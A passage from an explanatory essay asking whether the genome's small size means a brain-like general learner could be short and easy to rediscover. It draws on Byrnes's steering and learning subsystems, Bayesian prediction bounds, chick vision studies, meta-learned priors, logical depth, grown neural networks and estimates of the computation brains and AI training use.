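Byrnes's theory describes how the signals could stay short even when they concern things no ancestor encountered. He proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, when a child flinches at a scuttling insect, a Thought Assessor learns which patterns of cortical activity came just before the flinch. Those patterns may later include the word "spider", so hearing that there is a spider on her back is enough to frighten her. The genome has to specify only the flinch and the crude detector that triggers it, and learning extends the reaction to speech.

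A computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, which Marblestone describes in the Asterisk essay, shows how a simple innate cue can lead to a more complex concept. The model needs only a few inherited parts, starting with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the system learns to recognise hands from these events. Because people tend to look at their hands while using them, the system can then learn to tell where someone is looking, with the help of an innate face detector.

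Animals also seem to learn from training signals that are more specialised than a single reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the song the bird is trying to copy. Nobody has yet worked out the full set of training signals in humans, and Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed.

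### Which signals a learner needs

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates the signals that general intelligence requires from those that only make us human. He thinks a learner will probably need curiosity, at least early in training. It may also need guidance towards the right subjects, since a machine driven only by curiosity could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to get this guidance from the brainstem, which directs their attention to faces and speech. The steering subsystem may also help to set up the learning subsystem's architecture. Byrnes guesses that engineers could supply all of this without much trouble, since software can already tell speech from other sounds easily, but he allows that it could be very hard.

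He leaves social instincts off the list of requirements. Some people with little sympathy or guilt master science and carry out elaborate plans. One well-studied patient without a working amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, feels few negative social emotions but is still generally intelligent. These cases suggest that a learner can do without particular instincts, but they don't show that it could do without all of them at once, because each of these people still has most of the usual instincts. For example, a man who feels no guilt may have learned to talk because, as a baby, he found voices interesting and wanted his mother's attention.

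Large language models reach a high level of ability with much simpler training signals. This seems to count against Marblestone, but the models learn from text written by people, who had already chosen what was worth writing about. A machine that learned from cameras and microphones would have to make that selection itself. Whether a learner needs such built-in guidance is a separate question from how much experience the guidance could save.

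Byrnes and Marblestone agree on the two subsystems but expect the difficulty to lie in different places. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm is the great undiscovered idea, and that the signals a capable machine needs may be easy to supply. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone writes that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, and that training signals remain deeply underexplored. He also says that nobody knows how the cortex learns, so he can't mean that engineers have already found its algorithm. If he is right about the signals, a short learning algorithm is only part of what people would have to rediscover, and the description of the whole would be

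K(what a builder needs) ≤ K(learning algorithm) + K(architecture) + K(essential training signals),

up to a small constant. All three terms fit within the genome's limit, but a compact learner says nothing about the size of the last one. A thousand unrelated signals could also be harder to find than one elegant principle of the same total length, since working out one of them would give little help with the others.

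More signals are essential if the builder wants the machine to care about people as well as be capable. Byrnes thinks that social instincts underlie the desire to behave ethically, and that the circuits responsible may be "a frightfully complicated mess". A developer interested only in capability could leave those circuits out, and he expects most developers to do so.

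## How much learning a small inherited prior can save

### Evolution as pretraining

Developers make a large language model mainly by pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Evolution looks similar in that a baby also benefits from a long process before its birth. In his interviews with AI researchers, Patel repeatedly questioned this comparison because pretraining produces an enormous file of weights, whereas evolution has to pass its results on through a small genome.

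Kimi K2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, about 1,300 times as much as the genome's 775 megabytes. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would not fit in the high budget for the brain, 116 megabytes, at one byte per weight.

The genome could still generate many weights for the cortex from a short rule, as in the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues. But a language model's weights also record a vast number of separate facts, such as the capital of Peru and the plots of novels. No short rule can generate those facts without the text they came from.

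In 2025 Patel put the puzzle to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and suggested that evolution is closer to finding a learning algorithm than to pretraining. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy agreed that DNA is a remarkable feat of compression and includes learning algorithms, but added that engineers aren't trying to build animals. Marblestone replied to Patel that evolution stored its results mainly as innate behaviours and reward signals. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said on Patel's podcast that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires, and Marblestone suggested Byrnes's Thought Assessors as one.

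Patel also noted that developers can copy a finished model, so they benefit from storing answers that would take a long time to work out again, whereas each human brain has to train from the start. Marblestone thought that evolution might have stored little in the cortex partly because people's surroundings are so changeable.

### Saving data with a short description

The puzzle is less severe if a small inheritance can replace a lot of learning. Convolution, a standard design for networks that process images, is an example. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels and the first layer of a network has one unit per pixel. If every unit receives input from every pixel, the layer has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million, weights to learn. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input only from a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and all the units use the same nine weights. Real networks have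 many such sets of nine, but still far fewer weights to learn. Because the weights are shared, a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of the image can also detect it everywhere else.

A programmer can specify convolution in a line of code, and picking it from a list of a thousand designs would take only ten bits. Yet this small prior can make up for missing training data. The vision transformer has much less built-in knowledge of space, and when Google researchers introduced it in 2020, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images. It overtook them with 300 million, so the built-in assumption was no longer an advantage once there was enough data.

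A brain can inherit wiring that connects neurons mostly to their neighbours, but biologists know of no mechanism that copies a newly learned connection strength to every other position. The brain can therefore use only part of this trick. Marblestone, crediting the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, mentioned other assumptions that might reduce the training a vision system needs. For example, engineers could build in the knowledge that objects are bounded by surfaces and that one object can hide another.

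An inherited learning rule can also do a lot with few numbers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, started from a rule in which the change in a connection's strength is

Δw = m(Axy + Bx + Cy + D).

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and m is a signal, loosely like dopamine, that controls how much the connection changes. If every connection has its own A, B, C and D, the rule needs four numbers per connection. Wang and colleagues instead calculated each of A, B, C and D from one value for the sending neuron and one for the receiving neuron. For two groups of 100 neurons, this reduces 40,000 inherited numbers to 800.

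They used simulated evolution to find good values, then tested the rules in random mazes. Each agent started life with random connections, could see only the squares around it and had to learn the way to a hidden goal. In very difficult mazes, agents with 1,300 inherited numbers outperformed agents with more than 20,000. The agents with the larger inheritance used an LSTM, a network with a built-in memory. Its connections stayed fixed during life, so it could store what it learned only in the activity of its units. The other agents could store what they learned in their connections, which far outnumbered the units, so they had a larger memory despite their smaller inheritance.

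### A ceiling on what a prior can save

A standard result limits how much an inherited prior can reduce a learner's prediction errors, measured by log loss. If a learner gives probability p to what happens next, it loses log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, one bit at even odds, and about ten bits for an event given one chance in a thousand.

Suppose a program q, which is k bits long, predicts a stream of experience well. A learner that doesn't know which program to use can combine the predictions of all of them, giving each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. These weights add up to at most one, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The probability that this mixture gives to a whole stream x is

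M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) P_p(x),

where P_p(x) is the probability that program p gives to the stream. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for q alone:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) P_q(x).

Taking the logarithm of one over each side gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P_q(x)) + k.

Probabilities multiply along the stream, so their logarithms add up. The left side is therefore the mixture's total loss, and the right side is q's total loss plus k. However long the stream lasts, the mixture loses at most k bits more than q. If k is ten and q always predicts correctly with certainty, the mixture can give the correct outcome a probability of one half or less at most ten times. Programs that predict well gain weight as evidence comes in, so the mixture soon relies mainly on them. This is Bayesian learning, and the starting weights are its prior.

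The program q can itself be a learner, so it can stand for the learning procedure that a newborn inherits. Then k is at most about 6.2 billion, plus a little for the machinery that reads the DNA. The table spreads this upper limit over three bodies of experience and repeats the calculation for the two budgets for the brain. The first body of experience is a collection of 8.5 million words, mostly from parents talking to their children, that *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used in an experiment. The second is ten years of life at 16 waking hours a day, and the third is the 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, on which Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.

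| Experience | Whole genome (6.2 billion bits) | High budget (930 million bits) | Low budget (24 million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million words of speech | 730 bits per word | 109 bits per word | 2.8 bits per word |
| Ten years awake | 30 bits per second | 4.4 bits per second | 0.1 bits per second |
| 15.5 trillion tokens of text | 0.0004 bits per token | 0.00006 bits per token | 0.0000015 bits per token |

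An ideal learner would need at most 30 bits per second to make up for the missing genome. A single retina sends ten million bits per second, so the learner could get that information from what it saw.

For speech, the bound guarantees very little. The collection contains 17,096 different words, so a learner that guessed among them at random would lose only 14 bits per word. The whole-genome and high-budget limits are far above that, so the mixture might learn nothing useful from all 8.5 million words. The low-budget limit of 2.8 bits is also large, since a trained network in the same experiment lost about 4.3 bits per word on new text. A good prior could therefore matter a great deal for what a child learns from speech.

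Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz note in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that language models need five to six orders of magnitude more language than children do. The last row of the table suggests that a lack of innate knowledge doesn't fully explain this gap, because an ideal learner reading Kimi K2's training text would lose almost nothing per token by starting without the information in a genome. Real models may need so much text because their learning procedure is far from ideal, or because text leaves out things that children can see and touch.

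### What the bound leaves out

Nobody can run the ideal mixture, because it would have to try up to 2^k programs of k bits. If k were the size of the whole genome in bits, 2^k would have nearly 1.9 billion digits. Goodale and colleagues point out that even approximate Bayesian learning works only in very restricted domains. In 2022, the cognitive scientists Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi published one of the best examples, a program that learns artificial languages by searching for short rules. McCoy and Griffiths report that the program takes between a minute and seven days to learn one language.

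Patel and Marblestone discussed amortised inference, a practical alternative in which a network learns to go straight from an observation to a likely cause instead of testing every possible cause. Marblestone noted that people perceive things within milliseconds, which seems too fast for much testing. An inherited shortcut like this could save an enormous amount of computation even if it contained little information.

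The bound also doesn't cover goals. A learner can predict perfectly what a hen will do next without wanting to follow her. Two animals could make the same predictions and still need different instincts, so evolution has to supply some information that an animal can't get by watching the world.

An animal also has to survive while it learns. The bound limits the total loss over a lifetime, but most of that loss could still come in the first few days, and a mistake at the edge of a cliff counts the same as any other. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested chicks less than a day old on a board between a shallow drop and what looked like a deep one. The chicks always stepped off on the shallow side. The knowledge behind this might take few bits to specify, but a chick born without it might die in a fall before learning it.

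Inheriting k bits can reduce an ideal learner's total prediction error by at most k bits. The same bits can help a learner with limited computing power far more, because they spare it a search too long to finish. Experiments can't test the ideal learner, but they can compare animals with practical neural networks that get similar experience.

### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks suit such comparisons because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so experimenters can control everything they see. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, write that after seeing only one object, chicks can separate it from the background, recognise it from new angles and remember it when it is out of sight. Machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn to recognise objects.

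A chick that sees only one object still sees it a great many times, so that result may be weaker evidence for a strong inherited prior than it looks. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether a general-purpose network could learn as much from the same views. The chick data came from an earlier experiment in which birds hatched in darkness and lived alone between two display screens. For the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object turning through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on what they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one, and the experimenters measured where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 unfamiliar ranges of viewpoints.

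Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and sent a simulated animal with a camera on its head through it. They collected 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the chicks had lived. They then trained vision transformers on these images, without labels, to produce similar internal descriptions for frames within 300 milliseconds of one another. Such frames usually show the same object from slightly different positions, so this training encourages the network to ignore changes of viewpoint.

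The team tested each network by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier trained on labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 viewing ranges, the transformers recognised the objects in the remaining range at least as well as the chicks did. Performance rose steadily with the number of images used in the earlier training, from none to 80,000. Larger networks needed no more images than smaller ones. A second type of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of a video, also matched the chicks.

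The result favours a general learner with good data, though the networks had some advantages. Their classifiers were trained on labelled pictures of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. The transformers still matched the chicks when the labelled pictures came from only one viewing range, and a version with no labels did better than chance. The networks also went through their images 100 times, or 8 million presentations in total. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system could learn from about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in the first week, so the amounts are at least roughly comparable.

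The transformers did have an innate prior, because the engineers had built in the assumption that successive frames belong together, which takes very little code. Convolutional networks, which add a built-in spatial structure, beat the two types of transformer by 7.3% and 19.6%. Pandey and colleagues think this structure may explain the difference but say that the question needs more experiments. If the structure does explain it, the extra prior improved recognition but wasn't necessary for it.

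Unlike the networks, the chicks wanted to be near the object, because they had inherited the instinct to imprint. Without that instinct, the experimenters would have had no behavior to measure. Chicks also inherit preferences about what to look at. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported that chicks with no visual experience preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved in other ways. The evidence from chicks is therefore compatible with a general visual learner whose attention and goals come from more specific instincts.

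### Distilling a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a human-like head start in learning language. They began with a Bayesian model similar to Yang and Piantadosi's, which defines artificial languages by combining a few basic operations. One language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model's prior gives higher probability to languages with shorter definitions.

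The researchers used the model to generate thousands of languages, then used those languages to give an LSTM the same preference through meta-learning, which trains a system to learn. At each step, they copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a future copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 steps, the network's starting weights let it learn languages of this kind quickly.

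They tested the network on 56 languages that were new to it. It needed about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program, while an identical network with ordinary starting weights needed roughly ten times as many as the program. It was also much faster than the program, taking at most two and a half minutes per language. On the face of it, this is good evidence that an inherited starting point can replace a lot of data.

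The benefit for English was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths measured it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing among, so lower is better. After training on all 8.5 million words, the network with the special start scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of about 0.006 bits per word. In small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference of about 0.16 bits per word. The special start also made networks somewhat better at handling nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room". *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the work, disputes that the simulations support rapid learning of English, and the small gain on the full text is some reason to agree.

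In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues also doubt that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout learning, whereas this network only starts from favourable weights. In the relevant tests, McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network got better at predicting its training strings and worse at predicting new ones.

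They also found the original test too easy, because it considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test. But it could tell where a string should end only up to 38 As, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's program had learned the rule for any length. After training on ten strings with at most four As each, the network had managed up to 51. It had evidently started with some ability to count, which further training did not turn into an exact rule.

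Goodale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by generating 5,000 languages and varying how often the network trained on simple and complicated ones during meta-learning. If meta-learning gives the network a bias towards simplicity, training mostly on complicated languages should make it perform worse. The network did not need such a bias to do well. Training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism such as a counter. The benefit disappeared when the team replaced the LSTM with a type of network that cannot count in the same way.

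The original experiment is thus better evidence for the value of inheriting a useful starting point than for the value of inheriting a preference for simple rules. That starting point was large. The two main layers of the LSTM have about 17 million weights, which take up 67 megabytes at 32 bits each, more than half of the high budget for the brain. But if most of the benefit comes from a few mechanisms such as counters, a genome wouldn't need to store all those weights. It could specify the mechanisms directly, and a program for a counter takes only a few lines.

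## Short programs that are expensive to run

Critics of the argument from genome size can accept its byte counts and still object that a program's length doesn't show how much work it takes to run. They see the genome as a compressed program whose result appears only when it runs in a growing embryo. If there is no other way to get that result, an engineer who wants to build a brain will have to repeat the growth, however short the code is.

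### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends a measure of this work that he calls logical depth. An object is deep if every program close to the shortest one for producing it takes a long time to run. In a common version of the definition,

depth(x) = min { T(p) : p produces x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s }.

T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes, ℓ(p) is its length and K(x) is the description length of x. The small allowance s is there because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run far faster.

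A record of a million coin tosses has a description length of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Its depth is tiny, because the program only has to copy the record out. A million zeros are also shallow, but their description is short. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of pi, which look random but come from a small, slow program. Nobody has proved that a small, fast program for them is impossible.

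Rule 110 is an even smaller program that can take a long time to run. It works on a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so the whole rule is a list of eight outcomes, or eight bits. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, so computer scientists don't expect to find a general method for predicting a much later row without working through the steps in between.

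The result of a short rule can also be easy to predict. Under Rule 90, which also takes eight bits, a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces nested triangles, and simple arithmetic on the binary digits of a cell's position gives its colour, even in the billionth row. From the same start, even Rule 110 settles into a repeating pattern after nearly 3,000 steps that look unpredictable.

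The time a brain takes to grow doesn't show that the brain is deep. Bennett notes that an old rock can be shallow, because a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he also defines depth relative to a starting point. An object is deep in this sense if every near-shortest program that produces it from the starting point is slow. The critics need to show that the brain is deep relative to the genome and the cell that reads it.

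Bennett also argues that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. In his example, a single bacterium placed in a flask of sterile nutrient can quickly fill it with descendants, but he thinks nearly all the increase in organised complexity came with the first bacterium. A fertilised egg likewise contains the results of a very long evolutionary history, so much of the brain's depth may already be in the egg before growth begins. Growth can add only about as much depth as the computation it performs.

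### Wiring a fly's eye

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist in Berlin, argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that the information in a neural network has to unfold through growth, which takes time and energy, and that there is no shortcut. He uses Rule 110 to illustrate how a simple rule can have results that nobody can work out just by inspecting the rule. In an embryo, active genes change the cell, and the changed cell then activates other genes. Like Myers, he argues that the outcome also depends on each cell's neighbours and history.

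His research on fruit flies is a good example. A fly's eye has about 800 units, each with its own lens and six outer light-sensing cells that point in slightly different directions. Because the eye is curved, six cells in six different units point at the same spot. The nerve fibres from those six cells have to meet in the same column of the next layer, so across the whole eye about 4,800 fibres must each reach the correct column. A biologist might expect each fibre to need its own molecular address.

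In 2015 Hiesinger's group filmed the tips of the fibres growing in living fly pupae and built a computer model from the measurements. Three simple rules for where a tip anchors, how it extends and when it stops were enough to produce the wiring in the model. The fly's genome therefore doesn't need an elaborate code that matches every fibre to its partner.

But the finished wiring is so regular that an engineer could describe it without running the growth rules. A few lines of code could connect each column to six light-sensing cells at fixed distances and directions, with the pattern mirrored in the other half of the eye. The fly needs the growth process because it has no other way to build an eye.

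Growth also produces details that no formula predicts. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber, Hiesinger and colleagues studied a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs by chance between the left and right sides of a fly's brain. The amount of asymmetry varied even among genetically identical flies, and the more asymmetric ones walked straighter towards a dark stripe. This is clear evidence that accidents of growth affect behaviour. But all these flies could see and walk, so a builder could choose the asymmetry at random and still get a working fly.

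### The genome as a generative model

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains in more detail how a genome could be a compressed description. It compares the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can learn to generate new pictures of, for example, horses. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses each training picture into a short list of numbers, called latent variables. The other half, the decoder, expands such a list into a picture. Together the latent variables determine the picture, but none of them has to correspond to a leg or a tail.

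In this comparison, evolution does the encoding over many generations, DNA holds the latent variables, and the growing embryo does the decoding. Apart from the sequences of proteins and RNA, DNA mainly encodes how readily molecules stick to particular stretches of it, which helps determine which genes are active in each cell. As a cell changes type, it makes different proteins, which attach to other stretches of the same DNA, so the embryo keeps building new decoders as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney assume that the genome doesn't have to encode physics and chemistry and only has to steer them.

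They illustrate the steering with a 1957 picture by the biologist Conrad Waddington. A ball, representing a cell, rolls down a landscape whose valleys lead to different cell types. Ropes underneath, tied to pegs that represent genes, pull the landscape into shape. Each gene pulls on several places, and several genes affect each place, so nobody can find the gene for a particular valley.

This account explains why biologists can't read the brain's design from DNA one stretch at a time. It also explains how breeders can change one trait without disturbing the rest, even though most genes affect many traits. Combinations of genetic variants can shift a single trait, much as combinations of latent variables can add glasses to a generated face without changing its age.

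The analogy with an image generator is weaker support for the claim that the genome takes a lot of computation to run, since an image generator's decoder can finish in a fraction of a second. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how much of an embryo's development comes from the self-organising physics of its cells. The computation needed for a faithful simulation would depend heavily on the answer.

### Networks that grow

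Some computer scientists have tried to grow artificial networks instead of designing them. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) put the same small program in every unit of a network. The program uses information passed between neighbouring units to determine whether a unit should produce another one and how strong each connection should be. The network starts as a single unit or a minimal set of inputs and outputs, and grows for a fixed number of steps before it attempts a task.

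The team used simulated evolution to find programs for three tasks. In XOR, the network has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander it lands a simulated spacecraft.

| Task | Numbers in the program | Grown network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 14 | 4 units, 7 connections | Solved |
| CartPole | 162 | 10 units, 33 connections | 500 out of 500 |
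| Lunar Lander | 868 | 16 units, 78 connections | Average of 116, below the 200 that counts as solving it |

Each program contained more numbers than the network it grew had connections, the opposite of the genomic bottleneck. A program of fixed size could in principle grow a much larger network, but longer growth didn't reliably help. In a second version, which the team trained by calculating how to reduce the error, the Lunar Lander score peaked at 130 after 48 growth steps and was 110 after 128. A program of 13,739 numbers in this version also reached 93% accuracy on handwritten digits shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The compact code from Shuvaev and colleagues did slightly better on full-sized digits with a seventh as many numbers, and it generated the weights directly, without growth.

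A year later, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, let growth continue while the network was in use. Their networks had 32 or 64 units and could add or remove connections in response to activity and reward. Even networks that started with no connections could organise themselves to perform simple control tasks. The ability to rewire helped most with CartPole and with a foraging task in which food sometimes switched from one end of a five-cell track to the other. The search for a good program took at least 3.8 million trials (10,000 generations of at least 128 candidates, with three trials each), although a beginner could write a program to solve such a task.

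*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) grows networks by a process closer to an embryo's. Each genome contains 54 numbers, which describe how three chemical signals spread, when cells divide or become neurons, and how nerve fibres follow the signals. The researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them on CartPole. About 95% performed poorly, but 769 scored at least 475 out of 500 without any selection. CartPole is therefore a very modest test of growth, since about one random genome in 65 can solve it.

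The researchers then let the networks learn by changing their connections during the task. Even with the best learning settings for each network, the poor performers gained only 2 points on average, while networks that already scored between 350 and 450 gained 61. Learning evidently required a workable circuit to start from. The best settings also varied so much between networks that using the same settings for all of them lost between 52% and 100% of the possible benefit, depending on how well the networks had performed before learning. This variation was two to six times greater than in random networks with similar connections, which suggests that a learning rule may have to suit the structure that growth produces.

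These experiments show that local growth rules can produce working networks, but only small ones for simple tasks. By 2026, methods that skip growth had produced far larger networks, such as the one Hamidi and colleagues used for their memory tasks. Nobody has yet shown that growing a network gives an engineer something these methods can't.

### Whether an engineer can skip the growth

An engineer can reply to Hiesinger that the goal is a working learner, and that how an embryo would have built it doesn't matter. Raghavan and Thomson (2019) unintentionally illustrate this in *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*. They grew a layered network from a single cell, using waves of spontaneous activity and a local learning rule to organise the connections. This produced a pooling layer, in which each unit summarises a small patch of the layer below. Programmers have written pooling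 layers directly for decades, usually in one line of code.

Direct design can also use methods that growth can't, such as the shared weights of convolutional networks. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, has 61,706 weights. Barabási and colleagues dropped weight sharing because they considered it unbiological, so their version had 423,038. They generated these weights from wiring rules containing 29,457 numbers and got 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with about 99% for the ordinary network. The rules were more compact, but an engineer who wanted accuracy had no reason to use them.

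The reply doesn't require the brain itself to be shallow. A newborn's brain is one of many possible learners with the same abilities, so

min depth(y) ≤ depth(newborn brain),

where the minimum is over every learner y that works well enough. To defeat the reply, critics would have to show that all of these learners are deep, and the complexity of the one that evolution found is not enough to show that.

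Small circuits offer some evidence that different structures can do the same job. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit that controls a lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, although their neurons and connections differed widely. In the growing networks that Fehrman and colleagues simulated, the wiring that evolved also differed from run to run, and only some networks came to depend on neurons that appeared late in growth. But a human learning algorithm may allow less variation, because it is much more complex than a stomach rhythm or a reflex for following stripes.

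The reply would fail if the brain's learning depended on irregular details that only growth could supply. For example, each neuron's chemistry might have to match its neighbours' peculiarities so closely that neither a formula nor a random draw could replace it. The grown networks of Medvid and colleagues needed different learning settings, which hints at how this could happen. One could test this by building a simulation with the right kinds of neurons, connections and learning rules and seeing whether it still failed to learn, but nobody yet knows the cortex's learning rules. Mineault and colleagues warn that in AI safety research, models that describe only the brain's tasks or algorithms may similarly miss details that make people robust.

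A trained network depends on irregular detail, since nobody can write down a language model's weights without training it. An adult brain is probably similar, so Hiesinger's claim that there is no shortcut is much stronger for learning than for growth.

### What growth and learning would cost

The amount of computation needed to simulate growth depends almost entirely on the level of detail. A newborn's brain contains roughly 4 × 10^25 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Simulating nine months of growth this way would take about 10^48 updates of single atoms, each requiring many arithmetic operations. A much less detailed program that laid down 10^14 connections from known rules, using 1,000 operations for each, would need 10^17 operations. A gaming graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second could finish in about 17 minutes, if it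 had enough memory.

The amount of computation in a lifetime of learning is also uncertain, because nobody knows which of the brain's activities count as computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. His estimates from the brain's known signalling mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17, and he gave less than a 10% chance that matching it would take more than 10^21. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had earlier estimated 10^18 for a simulation of neurons that exchange pulses, and 10^43 for one that tracks individual molecules.

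A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^23 in 20 years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, about five times the brain's 20-year total. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish the figures for their newest models, so the table uses Grok 4 for comparison.

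| Operations per second | Total over twenty years | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 1/80,000 |
| 10^14, about one gaming card | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 1/800 |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 1/8 |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | about 1,300 times as much |

If a rented data-centre chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour, twenty years of learning at 10^15 operations a second would cost just under 900,000 dollars, which is a small sum for an AI company. The brain is cheaper to run, since it uses about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, roughly as much electricity as a European household uses in one year.

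Byrnes expects human-level AI to need even less computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one consumer gaming card could train such an AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. One gaming card would need about ten months to do a thousandth of that. Byrnes bases his guess on his views about which computations the brain performs. The guess is within Carlsmith's range, but the size of the genome is not evidence for it.

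All these totals assume a learner as efficient as the brain, and nobody knows how to build one. Training could also take too long, even with ample computing power. Developers shorten training by dividing the data among thousands of chips, but a child's experiences come in sequence, and what she does today affects what she can learn tomorrow. A machine that had to learn by handling real objects could not rush through twenty years of experience, although one that learned from recordings or in a simulated world might.

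Simulating growth molecule by molecule would take far more computation than today's computers can provide, but an engineer probably doesn't need to do it. Learning from experience is much harder to avoid, but by most of these estimates, a lifetime of it would take less computation than companies already use to train a single model.

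## Whether a short design is easy to rediscover

If a lifetime of learning takes less computation than companies already use to train one model, then engineers lack the algorithm rather than the computing power. The argument from genome size concludes that people can find this algorithm with modest effort because its description is short.

### The size of the search

Nobody will find the brain's algorithm by generating random programs until one particular string turns up. A computer that had tested 10^18 programs a second since the Big Bang would by now have tried about 2^118, enough to cover every program of 118 bits. But there are about 2 × 10^90 programs of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even the low budget for the brain is 24 million bits.

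Any string that works well enough will do, though. If a fraction f of the candidates work well enough, a random search takes about 1/f tries, however long the candidates are. The random genomes that Medvid and colleagues tested were 1,728 bits long, at 32 bits per number, yet about one in 65 could balance a pole. That was an easy task, and the researchers had already designed the growth process. Nobody knows what fraction of programs can learn as well as a person, and we can't work it out from the length of the genome.

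Feedback on partial success helps even more. Suppose a 300-bit design has 30 parts of 10 bits each, and a searcher can check each part separately. She then needs at most 30 × 2^10, or 30,720, tries. Natural selection relies on partial successes, and engineers can also reason about which candidates are worth trying. How hard a design is to find depends on how it breaks into parts and on what the searchers already know, so designs of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty.

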